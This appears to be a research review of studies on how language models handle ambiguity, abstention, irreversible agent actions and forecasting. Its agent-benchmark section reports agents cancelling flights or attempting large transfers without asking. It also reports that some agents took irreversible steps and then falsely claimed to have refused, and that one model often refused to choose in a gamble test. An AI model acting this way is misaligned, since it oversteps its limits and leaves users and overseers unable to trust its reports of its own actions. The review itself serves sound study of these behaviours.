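Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a version of Ellsberg's experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The model chooses an urn to draw from when red pays $20, then chooses again when black pays $20. Picking the known urn both times counts as ambiguity aversion. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each picked it both times in all 100 runs. In a review of 39 experiments on people, cited in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017), the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59%.

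The result is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it seems. If a model assigns equal probabilities to red and black in the unknown urn, every bet has an expected value of $10, so the model can pick the known urn every time and still maximize expected value. The published prompt also lists the known urn first in both questions, so a model that always chose the first option would give the same answers.

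Raising the unknown urn's prize to $21 would help distinguish between these explanations. The indifferent model would switch, since the unknown urn would be worth $10.50. A maxmin agent that thought the unknown urn might hold as few as 20 balls of either colour would keep choosing the known urn until the unknown urn's prize reached $50.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, and most chose the known urn nearly every time. One version of Olmo3 seemed neutral, but it was mostly following the order of the options. The study randomized that order, so the other models' preference is probably not an effect of it. But only one colour wins in this design, so a model would also choose the known urn if it had a precise belief that the winning colour was rare in the other urn.

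The two urns again had equal expected value if the colours were equally likely. When Tak and colleagues stated the probabilities and let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, the model almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. An agent that maximizes expected value and breaks ties in favour of known odds would behave this way in both tests.

### Wording, persona and training

Bini and colleagues also told twelve models to act as rational investors who maximize expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points across six preference questions, including the urn question. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by about the same amount. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to these questions. The researchers guess that training on human ratings is partly responsible.

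Tak and colleagues tested whether inducing sadness in language models would reduce their ambiguity aversion, as it does in people. Prompting Qwen3-4B to act sad slightly increased its preference for the urn with known probabilities. Adding a "sadness" vector to its internal activations reduced that preference, especially when the prize was large. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved erratically. If two ways of inducing the same mood change a model's ambiguity aversion in opposite directions, designers can't rely on it as a stable trait.

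Vague probabilities can also disrupt a model's choices. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) replaced percentages with phrases such as "highly likely" and found that the models' choices between gambles became inconsistent. The prompts told the models to answer without reasoning, which may have made the inconsistency worse. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that those trained to reason were insensitive to the order and framing of gambles. They also chose similarly whether they read the probabilities or had to infer them from a record of past outcomes. Conversational models were sensitive to order, framing and how they learned the probabilities.

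The urn results come from small or old models, and newer ones may behave differently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. Showing the choices together instead of separately moved Opus 5's figure by about 1.5 tokens but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

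These gambles involve risk, not ambiguity, because the model knows the probabilities. Still, a model that maximizes expected value this strictly might well choose the urn with unknown probabilities if it paid a dollar more. None of these studies tested a current frontier model on that choice.

Bini and colleagues deliberately kept their questions close to the originals, so a model may also be repeating the well-known human answer from its training data. Changing the subject matter makes this less likely. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices among insurance claims as well as urns with three levels of ambiguity. The models first wrote an assessment of each option, and the analysis used those assessments instead of the true composition of the urns. This makes the choices hard to interpret, since a model may avoid an ambiguous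 urn because of the ambiguity or just because it wrote a pessimistic assessment of that urn.

### Questions without answers

A model that accounts for its own uncertainty should sometimes decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. Some had unknown answers, some left out necessary information, and others rested on false premises. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers.

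*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that a reasoning model's internal state reflects whether a problem is solvable, but that the model often answers unsolvable problems anyway. If so, improving the model's representation of its uncertainty would not be enough without also giving it a reason to act on that representation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward models for guessing rather than admitting ignorance. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave this incentive in place.

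Under the usual scoring, even a maxmin agent has no reason to abstain, because a guess never scores below the zero given for abstaining. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses a point, and the agent thinks its answer has between a 30% and an 80% chance of being right. Answering is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 in the worst case, so a maxmin agent abstains. An agent with a precise credence of 55% expects to gain 0.1, so it answers. Failures to abstain are therefore better evidence about what developers reward than about whether models have precise or imprecise credences.

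### Unclear instructions and irreversible steps

For agents that can send money or delete files, it matters more whether they stop or ask before doing something they can't undo. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one version of each task and refuse or ask in the other, which contains a single change such as an ambiguous request or conflicting evidence. It passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

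| Model | All pairs | Ambiguous actions | High-stakes actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 53.3% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 43.3% | 6.7% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each task once, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The overall pattern is clearer, with the models on average acting correctly in 81% of the tasks that called for action and holding back correctly in 59% of those that did not. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

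The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of tasks where the user only asked for information. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory rebooking instructions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

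In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it took the irreversible step and then claimed to have refused. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in roughly 10% of the runs that involved changes.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites several similar results. Deng and colleagues found that search agents rarely ask about ambiguous queries, and Tang and colleagues found that agents often name a risk and then act anyway. On a benchmark by Kirmayr and colleagues, frontier models had a consistent success rate below 50% on tasks with ambiguous requests because they acted too early.

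A preference for urns with known probabilities seems to predict poorly whether an agent will check before it cancels a flight, though the comparison is loose because the urn studies mostly tested other models. Mikaelson and colleagues similarly warn that results from their own gambles may not predict how models behave as agents.

An explicit instruction can change this behaviour considerably. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that most agents have a strong "compulsion to act", but that telling them they could quit made them much safer and only slightly less helpful. Proprietary models responded especially well. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, and quitting is a crude response when a short question would be enough. Even so, the instruction is an easy way to get some of the caution that a maxmin rule is supposed to provide, without requiring a credal set.

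In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that an agent should act without asking if some action is acceptable under every reasonable reading of what the user wants. It should ask if each reading can be satisfied but no single action satisfies them all. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether eight or twelve people will attend a meeting can book a free room for twelve. If the only free rooms are on different floors and some guests might not be able to climb stairs, it may have to ask.

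Li and colleagues report that an agent can recognize uncertainty and still choose the wrong next step. Even when it correctly decides to ask, its question may be useless. Their rule for acting without asking resembles the unanimity test behind maximality, but it applies to what the user wants rather than to how the world works.

### Forecasts

The best observational evidence for precise credences comes from forecasting tournaments, where AI systems have to give exact probabilities and do very well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A mid-2026 post from the Forecasting Research Institute,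 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

Worst-case reasoning would do badly in such a tournament. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A maxmin forecaster whose credal set runs from 20% to 90% reports 50%, because that guarantees a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster that says 80% about events that happen 80% of the time has an average penalty of 0.16. Where models can learn to produce probabilities this accurate, replacing them with a wide range would discard useful information.

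However, the tournaments require a single number, so they cannot show whether a system would make better decisions with a range. Their questions are also the kind on which precise estimates should work best. A typical question in the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster can look up earlier quarters and recent trends, and the answer is known within months, so bot builders can see which methods work.

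Nobody has a comparable forecasting record on the questions that most concern DiGiovanni, such as how a policy will affect the development of superintelligence. A system's good scores at predicting car deliveries are weak evidence that its exact probabilities for those questions mean anything.

Tournaments also can't check the tiny probabilities that many catastrophic risks depend on. Suppose a system gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.1%, when the true probability is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the system would then get an excellent score despite underestimating each risk tenfold.
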